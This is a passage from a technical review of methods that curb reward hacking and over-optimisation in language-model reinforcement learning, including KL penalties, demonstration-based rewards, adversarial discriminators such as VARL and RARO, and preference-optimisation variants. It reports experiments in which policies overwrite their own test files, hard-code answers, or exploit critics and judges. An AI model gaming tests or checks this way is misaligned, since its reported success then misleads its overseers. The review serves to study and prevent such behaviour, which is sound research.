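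Resets did better in practice than this suggests. On summaries of Reddit posts, they raised a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate against the reference summaries from 62.2% to 78.1%, as judged by a larger reward model. Of the four models tested, only Qwen 2.5 1.5B gained nothing. Lowering the KL weight alone didn't match the result. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the gain to long training between resets, which let the policy settle in flatter regions where the reward model was more accurate. Resets can therefore improve optimisation against a fairly good reward, but they are a poor anchor to human behaviour because each one discards the previous reference.

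### Penalising distance under the default prompt

The usual penalty restrains the policy on the task it is being trained on. Zhao and colleagues avoid this with persona-preserving regularisation. They trained Qwen3-4B on coding problems in an environment with the same loophole as Wong and colleagues'. During training, a system prompt gave the model the persona of a programmer. They calculated the KL penalty on separate outputs that the policy generated under its default prompt, so its behaviour as a programmer could change as long as its default behaviour stayed the same.

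| Training | Accuracy, programmer prompt | Accuracy, default prompt | Hacking across four prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 43.3% | 0% |
| GRPO without a penalty | 45.4% | 43.3% | 42–55% |
| GRPO with the usual KL penalty | 40.7% | 42.0% | 0% |
| GRPO with the penalty under the default prompt | 44.2% | 45.1% | 0–0.2% |

At a weight of 0.05, both penalties practically eliminated hacking, but the usual one also removed most of the improvement in accuracy. The accuracy figures are noisy, with standard deviations of up to about six points, so the effect on hacking is much more certain than the difference in accuracy.

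The usual penalty worked at a surprisingly low weight. If a hack earns a reward of 1 on an unsolvable problem, the optimal policy at b = 0.05 hacks less than 10% of the time only when the reference model's probability of hacking is below about two in ten billion. Wong and colleagues had found hacks or attempted hacks in 0.09% of responses before training. The penalty therefore probably slowed the policy enough that it never learned the hack during the run, though it might have in a longer one.

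Zhao and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their own method. A policy can only learn a hack that it samples, and the anchor may make the first samples rarer. When they taught the model to hack through demonstrations instead, the method no longer prevented hacking under the training prompt, where the model hacked 74% of the time. But it still stopped most of the spread to other prompts, reducing the hacking rate there from 70% to 11%.

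In these supervised runs, training on stored outputs that the original model wrote under the default prompt worked about as well as the KL penalty. A fixed dataset can therefore serve the same purpose, even if a model wrote it.

### Why many recipes use a small penalty or none

Early work on training language models from human preferences adjusted the penalty automatically. According to Lambert, developers chose a target divergence, and a controller raised b when the policy's divergence was above the target and lowered it when the divergence was below. This made runs with different random seeds easier to compare. Current recipes mostly use a small fixed weight or, for verifiable rewards such as tests and checked answers, no penalty.

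Lambert's main reason is that verifiable rewards are much less prone to over-optimisation than reward models. Ackermann and colleagues' results with rules and judges support this. The penalty also slows learning, so GLM-5's developers removed it "to accelerate RL improvement". In TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, Lambert and colleagues found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they set b to zero.

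Long tasks have also changed which kind of drift makes training fail. An agent may take more than 20 turns, and the software that generates its outputs may use slightly older weights or different arithmetic from the software that trains it. Training then uses outputs to which the current policy assigns different probabilities than the sampling policy did. In TMax, this instability was absent below five turns and grew beyond ten. Newer methods measure the gap between the sampling policy and the training policy, and leave out tokens where the gap is too large.

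In *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, He, Qu and colleagues explain that staying near the initial model is meant to limit reward hacking, while staying near the current sampling policy keeps updates stable. That policy changes during training, so limiting the distance from it doesn't stop the model from reaching a reward hack through many small steps.

Dropping the penalty is reasonable when the tests are hard to game, but a verifiable reward can still be easy to game, as the overwritten tests in Wong and colleagues' environment show.

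## Building human demonstrations into the reward

Developers can compare the policy's outputs with human demonstrations and make the result part of the reward, instead of using a KL penalty to compare the policy with a frozen model. This reward can directly lower the probability of a hack that the policy has just tried, whereas a supervised loss only raises the probability of outputs in the dataset.

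### Matching the score of a demonstration

Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, proposed Reward Calibration from Demonstration (RCfD). Every training prompt x comes with a demonstration y′. A reward model R scores both the demonstration and the policy's response y, and the policy receives

−( R(x, y) − R(x, y′) )²

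If the demonstration scores 2, a response that scores 1.5 gets a reward of −0.25, and a hack that scores 9 gets −49. The highest possible reward is zero, for a response that scores exactly 2. The policy therefore gains nothing from extreme scores, where reward models are least reliable.

One experiment applied this to film reviews. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model continued positive reviews from their opening words, with the rest of each human review as the demonstration. The reward was a small classifier's score for positive sentiment. A larger Llama model then judged whether each review was positive and whether a person seemed to have written it.

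| Reviews | Average reward score | Judged positive | Judged human-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrations | 2.01 | 94% | 73% |
| Model before training | 1.10 | 73% | 68% |
| SFT | 1.58 | 77% | 60% |
| Reinforcement learning, no penalty | 2.96 | 94% | 9% |
| Reinforcement learning, KL weight 0.1 | 2.52 | 94% | 74% |
| Reinforcement learning, KL weight 0.3 | 2.01 | 89% | 66% |
| RCfD | 1.97 | 93% | 68% |

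RCfD prevented the collapse in naturalness and did better than SFT on both of the judge's questions. A KL penalty with a weight of 0.1 did slightly better than RCfD, but finding that weight required trying several. RCfD has no penalty weight to tune, and its target score is known before training starts.

Another task was to summarise Reddit posts. The demonstrations were model-generated summaries that human annotators had preferred to an alternative. Reinforcement learning without a penalty raised the reward to 5.64, well above the demonstrations' 4.14, and the judge still rated 98% of the summaries as natural. There was no over-optimisation for RCfD to prevent, so this task tests only whether RCfD can reach a target reward.

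RCfD scored 4.17, very close to the target, but its summaries averaged 138 tokens, compared with 40 for the demonstrations. Rita and colleagues then added a second squared distance, for length, with both distances on a common scale. The average length fell to 39 tokens, and the score stayed close to the target at 4.23. Adding an ordinary length penalty with a carefully tuned weight gave 50 tokens and a score of 4.68.

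A response can match a demonstration's score without resembling the demonstration, as the long summaries show. This also happened in the paper's first experiment, where the reward was the average log-probability that a frozen model gave to a continuation of a Wikipedia article. Human text averaged −1.95 per token. Reinforcement learning without a penalty reached −0.19 by repeating the same sentences. RCfD reached −1.94, close to the human average, but the judge accepted only 33% of its text as human, compared with 73% of the real articles. Text from the model without reinforcement learning, sampled at a slightly lower temperature to make improbable tokens rarer, was also accepted 33% of the time.

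The squared distance also gives no protection when the reward is pass or fail. If the demonstration passes, its score is 1, and the formula gives 0 to a response that passes and −1 to one that fails. This is the ordinary reward minus one, so a program that passes by overwriting its tests still gets the highest score.

### Adversarial imitation

One way to compare more than a single score is to train a classifier to find whatever distinguishes the policy's outputs from the demonstrations. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, introduced this method for simulated robots and other control tasks. It repeats three steps:

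1. The policy acts, and the trainer records each situation and the action the policy took in it.
2. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell these records from the demonstrator's.
3. The policy takes a reinforcement learning step towards actions that the discriminator attributes to the demonstrator.

Let C be the discriminator's estimate of the probability that an example came from the demonstrations. If it sees equal numbers of examples from each source, the best possible estimate is

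C(z) = h(z) / ( h(z) + p(z) )

where h(z) is the share of demonstrations with feature z, and p(z) is the share of the policy's outputs with that feature. A hack that appears in 1% of the demonstrations and 49% of the outputs gets a rating of 0.01/0.50, or 0.02.

A reverse KL penalty against human data requires the ratio h/p, where h and p are the probabilities of an output under the human data distribution and the policy. A discriminator can estimate this ratio from samples alone as C/(1 − C), where C is its predicted probability that the output came from the human data. The estimate may still be wrong, especially for outputs unlike those in the discriminator's training data.

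Ho and Ermon showed that their objective minimises a different measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, plus an optional term that favours varied actions. With P for the policy, Q for the demonstrator and M for the average of the two distributions, they define it as

D(P‖M) + D(Q‖M)

It stays finite even when the policy does something the demonstrator never does, because M gives that action some probability.

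"Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning" reports tests of its method on nine control tasks, from balancing a pole to making a simulated humanoid walk. On the humanoid task, the method matched the demonstrator with every size of dataset tested, while behaviour cloning never got above 60% of the demonstrator's performance. A cloned policy that makes a small mistake can reach a situation the demonstrations don't cover, and its errors then compound. The adversarial method scores what the policy does in the situations it actually reaches. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations on one task, moving a simple arm to a target, and it needs no interaction with the environment. The demonstrators in these experiments were policies trained by reinforcement learning, not people.

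### Combining a discriminator with a verifier

Imitation alone gives no credit for doing better than the demonstrators. *Right in the Right Way* therefore combines a discriminator with a verifier, which is a program or model that checks whether an output succeeds. The method, Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (VARL), multiplies their verdicts:

R(x, y) = V(x, y) · C(φ(y), x)

V is 1 if the output passes and 0 if it fails. C is the discriminator's rating, between 0 and 1. The feature map φ determines which parts or properties of the output the discriminator receives. The policy maximises the average of this reward, minus a KL penalty in some experiments.

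The discriminator starts as a copy of the policy's starting model with a classifier added on top. It maximises

E[ log C(φ(y′), x) ] + E[ log(1 − C(φ(y), x)) ]

where y′ is a demonstration and y is an output from the policy. A training step goes as follows:

1. The policy writes eight outputs for each of 128 prompts, and the verifier checks them.
2. The feature map processes the outputs that passed, and the discriminator rates them.
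3. GRPO updates the policy, using the product of the two verdicts as the reward.
4. The discriminator trains on equal numbers of demonstrations and passing outputs.

Failed outputs get no reward regardless of the discriminator's rating, so the discriminator doesn't need to be trained on them. Leaving them out also keeps it from relying on obvious mistakes to recognise the policy's outputs.

With an ideal discriminator, the expected reward for a prompt is

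(pass rate) · ( ½ − ¼ Σ (h − p)² / (h + p) )

where the sum runs over all features and p now refers only to passing outputs. The sum is 0 when the policy matches the demonstrations and 2 when the two have nothing in common. A policy that passes 60% of the time in the same way as the demonstrators earns 0.3 on average. One that always passes by a method no demonstrator used earns zero.

Adversarial training tends to be unstable because each network's target moves as the other learns. The discriminator in VARL trains alone for the first 20 steps, then updates only when its accuracy on the latest batch is below 80%, so that it doesn't get too far ahead of the policy. Half of the policy outputs it trains on are recent, and half come from a store of earlier ones. These measures reduced the instability but didn't eliminate it.

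### Adding or multiplying the two verdicts

A simpler option would be to add the two verdicts. Suppose the discriminator rates a hack 0.02 and honest work 0.5.

| Output | Verifier | Discriminator | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt that succeeds | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Hack | 1 | 0.02 | 1.02 | 0.02 |
| Honest attempt that fails | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

With the sum, the hack earns about twice as much as the failed honest attempt, even though the discriminator has detected it. An honest attempt would have to succeed more than 52% of the time to earn more than the hack on average, whereas with the product 4% is enough. Multiplying therefore favours honest work even on problems the policy solves only occasionally.

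On a problem the policy can never solve, the hack keeps an advantage of 0.02. This incentive is weak only if the trainer doesn't scale it up. Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so in a group of hacks and failures, the hack's advantage would be as large as if it had earned the full point. VARL omits this division. A KL penalty could also limit the effect of so small an advantage. At a penalty weight of 0.1, a hack with a reference probability of 0.1% would stay at about 0.1%.

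A different transformation of the rating would remove the hack's advantage over failing. If passing outputs earned ln(C/(1 − C)) instead of C, the hack would get −3.9, which is worse than the zero for failing. But a correct solution that the discriminator rated 0.3 would get −0.85, so the policy would also earn more by failing than by solving the problem in a slightly unusual way. *Right in the Right Way* rejects this version for that reason, and because its rewards have no upper or lower limit.

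The experiments match the calculation. Adding or multiplying made little difference in bug fixing, where the rating improves gradually as edits get smaller. The choice mattered much more in Countdown-Code, where the model can edit its own test file, because the policy could still get substantial reward from hacks under the additive version.

### Bug fixes and stories

The bug-fixing experiment used 22,000 faulty Python programs from programming competitions, each with a fix written by a person. The model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and an output passed if it satisfied all the tests. The feature map removed the model's reasoning and kept only the code, because the human fixes included no reasoning.

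VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65%, about as much as reinforcement learning on the tests alone, but with smaller edits. The model trained only on the tests tended to rewrite whole programs, even though it was prompted not to. The number of tokens the VARL model changed followed nearly the same distribution as in the human fixes. SFT and a policy trained on the discriminator's rating alone also made small edits, but neither was much more accurate than the starting model.

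One faulty program used the wrong symbol for powers and also lost a list by sorting it incorrectly. The SFT model fixed the symbol but not the sorting error. The model trained only on the tests wrote a new program, which was also wrong. The VARL model fixed both errors and left the rest of the program unchanged.

For stories, the demonstrations were 25,000 highly rated responses to writing prompts on Reddit. The verifier was a language model that chose between the policy's story and the human one, so this reward was much easier to exploit than a set of tests. A stronger judge with a different prompt did the final evaluation. VARL raised the share of stories that beat the human one from 2% to 22%. Reinforcement learning without the discriminator won slightly more often, but more than half of its stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories, and about 30% were overwritten.

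Another model labelled 200 stories from each method on 15 features, such as genre, pacing and amount of dialogue. VARL's stories were more varied than those from ordinary reinforcement learning and closer to the human ones in total variation distance. Adding a KL penalty to ordinary reinforcement learning also brought its stories closer to the human ones, but the strongest penalty tried limited the gain in wins and still left them further away than VARL's. This is fairly good evidence that a discriminator can keep a policy's writing human-like. It doesn't show that the policy would write varied stories for the same prompt, because the comparison pools stories across prompts.

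The feature map affected how stable training was. When the discriminator was given whole stories, it relied heavily on their length. The policy's stories then swung between long and short, and its reward suffered. In the main experiment, a language model first described each story's plot, characters, coherence, style and originality in a few sentences, and the discriminator received only this description. Training became steadier, but the discriminator could no longer respond to anything the description left out. The choice of feature map therefore determines which kinds of drift the discriminator can help prevent.

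### The Countdown-Code experiment

VARL's test against reward hacking used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and 15,000 arithmetic problems from Countdown-Code. The feature map removed the reasoning and kept the solution file and the test file, so the discriminator's input included any tampering. All the methods started from a model trained by SFT on the demonstrations.

The SFT model solved about 20% of the problems. VARL raised this to 60%, close to the result of training on the true reward, and the final model hacked 1% of the time. Models trained with reinforcement learning on only the proxy reward hacked more than 96% of the time, whether the KL weight was 0, 0.001 or 0.01.

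The KL penalty may have failed because its weights were too small, which is a simpler explanation than the one in *Right in the Right Way*. The paper argues that the penalty works token by token, so a hacked output that reuses familiar tokens can stay close to the reference, but the tokens' divergences add up to the divergence of the whole output. With a reward of 1 for passing, even a weight of 0.01 would let the optimal policy hack an unsolvable problem almost every time if the reference model did so once in a trillion attempts. Zhao and colleagues eliminated hacking in their environment with a weight of 0.05. The comparison therefore shows that VARL beats very weak KL penalties, but not how it would do against a well-tuned one.

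The VARL policy discovered the hack, and hacking rose around step 30 before quickly falling back to near zero. This is probably because a discriminator can learn to recognise a hack only once the policy produces it often enough. Some hacking may therefore have to occur before the reward penalises it.

The demonstrations in this experiment came from o4-mini, an OpenAI model, and a tenth of them hacked the test. *Countdown-Code* found that contaminated demonstrations can lead to hacking during later reinforcement learning, so VARL's low final rate is impressive. It is also lower than the theory predicts. If every honest attempt passed, hacks and honest solutions would receive the same reward once hacks made up 10% of the policy's outputs, because an ideal discriminator would then rate both 0.5. Below 10%, hacks would receive more reward than honest solutions.

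The rate may have been lower because the store of earlier outputs still contained the hacks from around step 30, which kept the discriminator flagging them. The run also made only one pass through the problems, and a longer run might have drifted back towards the demonstrators' own rate of hacking.

The experiment also doesn't test human data. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, trained more than 500,000 agents on control tasks with both human and artificial demonstrations. They concluded that artificial demonstrations are a poor substitute for human ones when evaluating these methods, and that an algorithm tested only on artificial data may perform poorly on human data. Human solutions to the Countdown-Code problems would probably be more varied than o4-mini's, which could make the discriminator's task harder.

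The hack was also unusually easy to detect. An honest answer returns the test file unchanged, so comparing the two versions of the file would have caught it. A program that handles only the tested cases would be harder to distinguish from honest work. Finally, the models in all three VARL experiments had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, and nobody has shown that the method works at the scale of current frontier models.

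### Demonstrations in place of a verifier

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) uses demonstrations without any verifier. In its method, Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization (RARO), a discriminator called the critic receives the policy's answer and the demonstrator's answer to the same question. The critic writes out its reasoning, then labels one answer as the demonstrator's or declares a tie. The policy earns 1 if the critic picks the policy's answer and 0.6 for a tie.

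In the mathematics experiments, the critic received a reward of 1 for a correct choice and 0.55 for a tie. Naming a winner therefore gave a higher expected reward than declaring a tie only when the critic had a better than 55% chance of being right. Without the tie option, a critic facing two equally good answers would have to guess, and the policy's reward would be mostly noise. On one task, the critic's rate of declaring ties stabilized at about 70%.

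The table compares RARO with SFT and with reinforcement learning that uses a reliable verifier. The Countdown task here is a plain arithmetic puzzle with no test file to edit.

| Task and policy size | Source of demonstrations | SFT | RARO | Reinforcement learning with a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5B | GPT-5 | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath (general mathematics), 7B | Reference answers in the dataset | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
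| Poems preferred to the human poem, 7B | People | 5.9% | 25.0% | No verifier available |

RARO recovered most of the benefit of a verifier on Countdown and over half of it on DeepMath, whereas the discriminator alone did not improve accuracy in the bug-fixing experiment. The critic's reasoning may explain much of the difference. When Cai and colleagues removed the reasoning, the critic output a tie every time, and the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on DeepMath fell from 41.3% to 35.9%.

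A policy trained without a verifier can exploit the critic instead of a faulty test. Cai and colleagues found that the policy used one trick until the critic learned to recognise it, moved on to others, and returned to the first after the critic had forgotten it. To prevent this, they drew half of the critic's training examples from a store of all past answers. Without the store, the critic's reward began to swing severely after about 300 steps, and the critic eventually output a tie every time, which stopped the policy from learning.

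Even with the store, the rewards oscillated during training on poetry, although the poems improved overall. On Countdown, RARO needed more training steps than reinforcement learning with a verifier to reach a similar accuracy, and each step took 15% longer. On DeepMath, each step took 32% longer. For tasks with a usable but imperfect verifier, these results are a reason to keep the verifier and add a discriminator, as VARL does.

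## Training with a fixed set of human preferences

Preference data can contribute to drift or limit it, depending on how developers use it. They usually fit a reward model to the data, which gives the policy a proxy reward to exploit. They can also keep training the policy on the stored responses, which keeps it closer to what people preferred.

### Fitting a reward model to pairs

Each record contains a prompt x, a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻. Most reward models follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a judge prefers y⁺ depends only on the difference between the two scores:

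P(y⁺ preferred) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

A response that scores 2 points higher than another has a predicted 88% chance of being preferred. Training adjusts the scores to minimise L(r), the average of −log P over the dataset.

L(r) includes only the stored responses, so the reward model must extrapolate to score any other response. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) describes the usual procedure, in which the reference model writes both responses and people choose between them. The reward model therefore learns to rank outputs like those the policy produces before reinforcement learning, and its scores become less reliable as the policy's outputs move away from these.

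Training a reward model on human labels doesn't prevent reward hacking. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) ran on-policy reinforcement learning against two such models in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. One was trained on clinical psychologists' judgements of counselling replies, and the other on people's preferences between stories. In both cases the reward kept rising while the score on an outside benchmark rose and then fell, from a peak of 3.69 to 3.37 for counselling and from 58.9 to 54.8 for stories. By the end, about 60% of the counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

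One remedy is to estimate how uncertain the reward is, often with an ensemble of reward models, as the survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes. Another is to assume the worst case wherever the preference pairs don't determine the reward.

### Optimising against the least favourable reward

Many reward functions fit a finite set of pairs almost equally well, and they can disagree widely about responses that the pairs don't cover. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, judge each policy by the reward function that is least favourable to it while still fitting the pairs. The policy π maximises

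min over r of { η · E[ r(x, y) − r(x, y₀) ] − η · b · D(π‖ref) + L(r) }

Here y is the policy's response, y₀ is a response from some baseline, and b is the KL weight. The weight η sets how much fit the adversary may give up to lower the policy's score. If the pairs don't support a high score, the adversary can remove it while barely worsening L(r), so the policy gains nothing by pursuing it. The baseline is necessary because L(r) depends only on differences between scores. Without it, the adversary could lower every response's score by the same arbitrarily large amount without changing L(r).

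Searching over reward functions for every candidate policy would be impractical, but two steps simplify the problem. The first swaps the order, so that the reward function comes first and the policy responds to it. A minimax theorem allows this if the set of reward functions is convex or close to it, as it is for linear functions. The second step takes the earlier formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty and solves it for the reward:

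r(x, y) = b · log( π(y|x) / ref(y|x) ) + b · log Z(x)

Each reward function now corresponds to a policy, so the whole problem can be written in terms of π. The term with Z cancels, which leaves a loss to minimise:

−E[ log σ( b · log( π(y⁺|x)/ref(y⁺|x) ) − b · log( π(y⁻|x)/ref(y⁻|x) ) ) ] − η · b · E[ log π(y₀|x) ]

The first part is the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way to train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The second is the ordinary likelihood loss on demonstrations, weighted by w = η · b. Liu and colleagues use the preferred responses as the baseline and call the method Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO).

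Their smallest example has three possible responses, a, b and c, with true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The reference model produces them 45%, 45% and 10% of the time, and the dataset is a single pair in which a beat b. DPO's loss is at its minimum whenever b has zero probability, however the rest is split between a and c. A policy that produces a and c equally often therefore minimizes the loss, even though its average true reward is 0.5, compared with 0.675 for the reference model. With the likelihood loss on a, the only solution is to produce a every time.

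### The coverage assumption and the guarantee

The theorem compares the trained policy with any target policy that the dataset covers. Take a reward function r and look at its error in the difference between two responses. The coverage coefficient C is the largest possible ratio, over all reward functions considered, of

- the average error when one response comes from the target policy and the other from the baseline, to
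- the root-mean-square error on the stored pairs.

If C is small, a reward function that is accurate on the pairs is also accurate about the target policy. If the target policy often does something that never appears in the pairs, C can be infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee for that target.

With N pairs and true rewards between 0 and R, the trained policy's average true reward falls short of the target's by at most

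[ √6 · (1 + e^R)² · (C² + 1) · ι + 4 · D(target‖ref) ] / (4√N)

with high probability, where ι grows slowly with the complexity of the reward functions. The shortfall shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, so halving it takes four times as many.

To serve as an anchor, the dataset must cover good behaviour, but it need not include every hack, because the adversary already assigns low scores to behaviour whose reward the preference pairs don't determine. However, the true reward in the theorem is whatever drives the judges' choices. If people reading a program don't notice that it overwrites its tests, their preferences may favour the hack, and the guarantee may then apply to a reward that favours it too.

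The bound is also far too loose to predict results. With R = 5, C = 1 and ι at its minimum of about 1, it drops below 5, the entire range of the reward, only after about 30 million pairs. The bound supports the form of the loss, but the size of the benefit has to be measured in experiments.

### What the experiments measured

Liu and colleagues trained two chat models of about 7 billion parameters separately with DPO and with RPO. On 150 held-out prompts for each model, GPT-4 preferred RPO's answers to DPO's 56% and 54% of the time, which is within the range of chance for so few prompts. RPO also scored slightly higher than DPO on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation, with 7.38 against 7.28 for one model and 7.92 against 7.69 for the other.

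They also tracked the probability of the preferred responses during training. It fell steadily under DPO, which they regard as over-optimisation, and much less under RPO. But RPO's added loss directly raises this probability, so the fall would have been smaller whether or not the answers improved.

A fall in the preferred response's probability isn't always a bad sign. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Importance of Online Data* that the best response may be missing from the dataset. Suppose a model with linear scores places the preferred response halfway between the rejected one and a better one that nobody collected, and all three start with a probability of one third. Training on the pair can then raise the missing response to 67% while the preferred one falls to 24% and the rejected one to 9%. A strong likelihood loss on the preferred response would hold back this improvement.

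RPO trains offline, on stored responses rather than ones the policy generates during training. Most of its preference pairs came from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which language models wrote the responses and GPT-4 rated them, so the experiments don't test human preferences.

### Adding a KL penalty on fresh samples

DPO's loss includes the reference model, but it constrains the policy only on the stored responses. Suppose the reference model gives two stored responses a probability of 50% each and never produces a third response. A policy that gives the stored responses 49.5% each and the third 1% has the same DPO loss as the reference model, because the loss depends only on the ratio between the stored responses' probabilities. Yet the policy's divergence from the reference model, D(π‖ref), is infinite.

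Song and colleagues prove that DPO can guarantee a good policy only if the reference model gives every possible response a reasonable probability. Online reinforcement learning with a KL penalty requires this only for responses from policies near the reference model, because the penalty keeps the trained policy close to it. If the learned rewards lie between −R and R and the penalty has weight b, the policy's KL divergence from the reference model stays below 2R/b.

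Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO) adds to DPO a penalty on D(π‖ref), the policy's divergence from the reference model. At each step, the trainer computes the DPO loss on a batch of stored pairs, then samples answers from the current policy to estimate D(π‖ref). The new answers don't need labels, and the method doesn't use a reward model.

When trained to summarise Reddit posts using human preferences, a 2.8-billion-parameter model had a win rate of 50.5% with HyPO and 44.4% with DPO, as judged by GPT-4. The divergence was 49 with HyPO and 69 with DPO. For a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the win rate was 46.4% with HyPO and 42.2% with DPO. PPO, which optimises a reward model on the policy's own samples, had a higher win rate than HyPO. In a chat experiment on UltraFeedback, DPO lowered Llama 3 8B's MT-Bench score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO kept it almost unchanged at 8.09.

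HyPO trains the policy on preference pairs and uses a KL penalty to keep it close to the reference model. HyPO and DPO used the same preference data, so HyPO's advantage is evidence that the KL penalty helps.

### Mixing stored and fresh pairs

A developer can also train on a mix of stored pairs and new pairs that the model writes. *SIMPLEMIX* (Li and Khashabi, 2025) drew half of its pairs from a stored dataset and half from the model's own responses, then ran ordinary DPO. A reward model chose the winner and loser among the model's responses. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a GPT-4 model compares each answer with one from GPT-4. Every method used the same number of UltraFeedback pairs.

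| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tülu 3 8B SFT |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.4% | 8.5% |
| Stored pairs | 27.9% | 14.2% |
| Fresh pairs | 27.3% | 15.2% |
| Stored pairs with HyPO's KL penalty | 27.9% | 18.1% |
| Half stored, half fresh | 29.4% | 20.6% |

An equal split also did better than the other ratios tried. With Llama, fresh pairs did better than stored ones by 5.7 percentage points in mathematics and 7.0 in coding, but worse by 2.9 points in creative writing and 3.3 in personal recommendations. This modestly supports continuing to use outside data for tasks with no single right answer, which are also the tasks where verifiable rewards are hardest to build.

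The stored responses may have helped partly because stronger models, including GPT-4, wrote some of them. When Li and Khashabi tried to get the same variety from the model itself, by raising the sampling temperature or prompting for different answers, the responses and the results both got worse. Keeping only the best 40% of the stored pairs improved the mixture further.

In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared preference pairs drawn from the model's own responses, from other models' responses, or from both. For each prompt, they collected four responses from the Tülu model and four from other open models, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored them from 0 to 9. Pairs with one response from each source worked best, beating pairs with only outside responses by 1.38 points on average and pairs with only the model's own by 2.56.

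In those pairs, either source could win. He and colleagues then fixed the winner's source and kept the proportions the same:

| Preferred response | Rejected response | Average of three benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Either source | The other source | 29.39 |
| The model's own | Outside | 23.37 |
| Outside | The model's own | 15.88 |

They suspect that the model learned to recognise a response's source from superficial features and ignored its quality. The obvious way to build a human anchor, preferring every human response and rejecting every model response, is also the worst arrangement. The outside responses here came from other models, but a developer who pairs human and model text should still include cases where the model's response is better.

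Response quality mattered even more than the mixture. Training on pairs whose preferred response scored 8 or 9 gave results 9.35 points higher than training on pairs whose preferred response scored 6 or less, with the same score gap between preferred and rejected responses. A score gap of two or three points worked better than a smaller or larger one.

### Starting the policy partway through a stored response

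Chang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF*, use stored text during full on-policy reinforcement learning. Their method, DR-PO, changes where the policy starts writing:

1. The trainer picks a stored response and cuts it off at a random point.
2. The current policy receives the prompt and the partial response, and writes the rest.
3. A reward model scores the result, and the trainer subtracts a KL penalty with the SFT model as the reference.
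4. PPO updates the policy on the part that it wrote.

Starting from a partial response lets the policy train on situations it might rarely reach on its own. Chang and colleagues prove that a version of the method learns a policy about as good as any that the stored data covers, given enough labelled pairs and stored responses.

In their theory, the partial responses come from the SFT model. In the main experiment, on the Reddit summaries, the partial responses came from human-written summaries, and the reward model learned from a separate set of human preferences. GPT-4 compared each method's summaries with the human ones.

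| Method | Win rate against human summaries | Reward score | KL divergence from the SFT model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 31.6% | −0.51 | – |
| DPO | 52.6% | – | 37.3 |
| PPO | 62.3% | 1.17 | 16.3 |
| DR-PO | 70.2% | 1.52 | 16.8 |

DR-PO improved on PPO by nearly eight percentage points at almost the same distance from the SFT model. In a separate comparison with one run per setting, the win rate was 60.7% without partial responses, 66.5% when half of the samples used them, and 68.5% when all did. DR-PO also did better on news articles, where its Reddit-trained policy won 12.0% of comparisons and PPO's won 8.5%.

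These results show that the method improves optimisation, but Chang and colleagues did not test whether it prevents reward hacking. It might help on problems that are too hard for the policy. On the difficult coding problem discussed earlier, hard-coded answers outnumber real solutions twenty to one among rewarded attempts. If giving the policy half of a human solution raised the rate of real solutions to one in five and left the rate of hard-coded answers at one in fifty, real solutions would outnumber hard-coded answers ten to one.

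DR-PO's update doesn't train the policy to write the human-written part, though. In use, the policy has to write the beginning itself, and nothing in the method makes it begin as a person would.

### What carries over to on-policy training

Only DR-PO trains the policy on rewards for its own current outputs.

| Method | Who labelled the preferences | What the policy writes during training |
|---|---|---|
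| RPO | Mostly GPT-4 | Nothing |
| HyPO | People for summaries, GPT-4 for chat | Answers for the KL penalty, without rewards |
| SIMPLEMIX | A reward model, for the fresh pairs | Nothing; the starting model writes the fresh pairs beforehand |
| AIR | A language model | Nothing; the starting model writes its responses beforehand |
| DR-PO | People | The rest of each partial response |

Success on stored preference pairs is weak evidence that a method will work in on-policy training. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) examines an objective that rewards varied outputs and has no reference model. Its offline form, SimPO, works well, but the same objective fails when the policy learns from its own samples. The paper concludes that a reference model is neither necessary nor sufficient to prevent over-optimisation on stored pairs, where stability depends on the learning rate, the size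 of the model and how strongly the reference model already favours one response.

RPO's guarantee doesn't apply to the usual on-policy setup either. It requires a reward function that changes to the policy's disadvantage, whereas a frozen reward model continues to give a hack high reward. With a frozen reward model, adding a likelihood loss on preferred responses is the same as adding demonstrations, so its weight also has to match the hack's reward advantage.

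The pairs themselves could do more, because they include rejected responses. Suppose a hack earns D more reward than honest work, has probability p, and appears in the stored pairs as the response that lost to an honest one. The reward pushes the log-odds of hacking up by D · p(1 − p). Demonstrations with weight w push them down by w · p, which is tiny while the hack is rare. A DPO loss with weight v pushes them down by

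v · b · σ( b · (u − u₀) )

where u is the current log-odds of hacking and u₀ is the reference model's. At the start u equals u₀, so the push is v · b/2, however rare the hack is. With D = 3 and a hack that begins at one in a thousand, demonstrations need a weight of about 3 to hold it back, while the pairs need only v · b above 0.006. With b = 0.1, that means v above 0.06.

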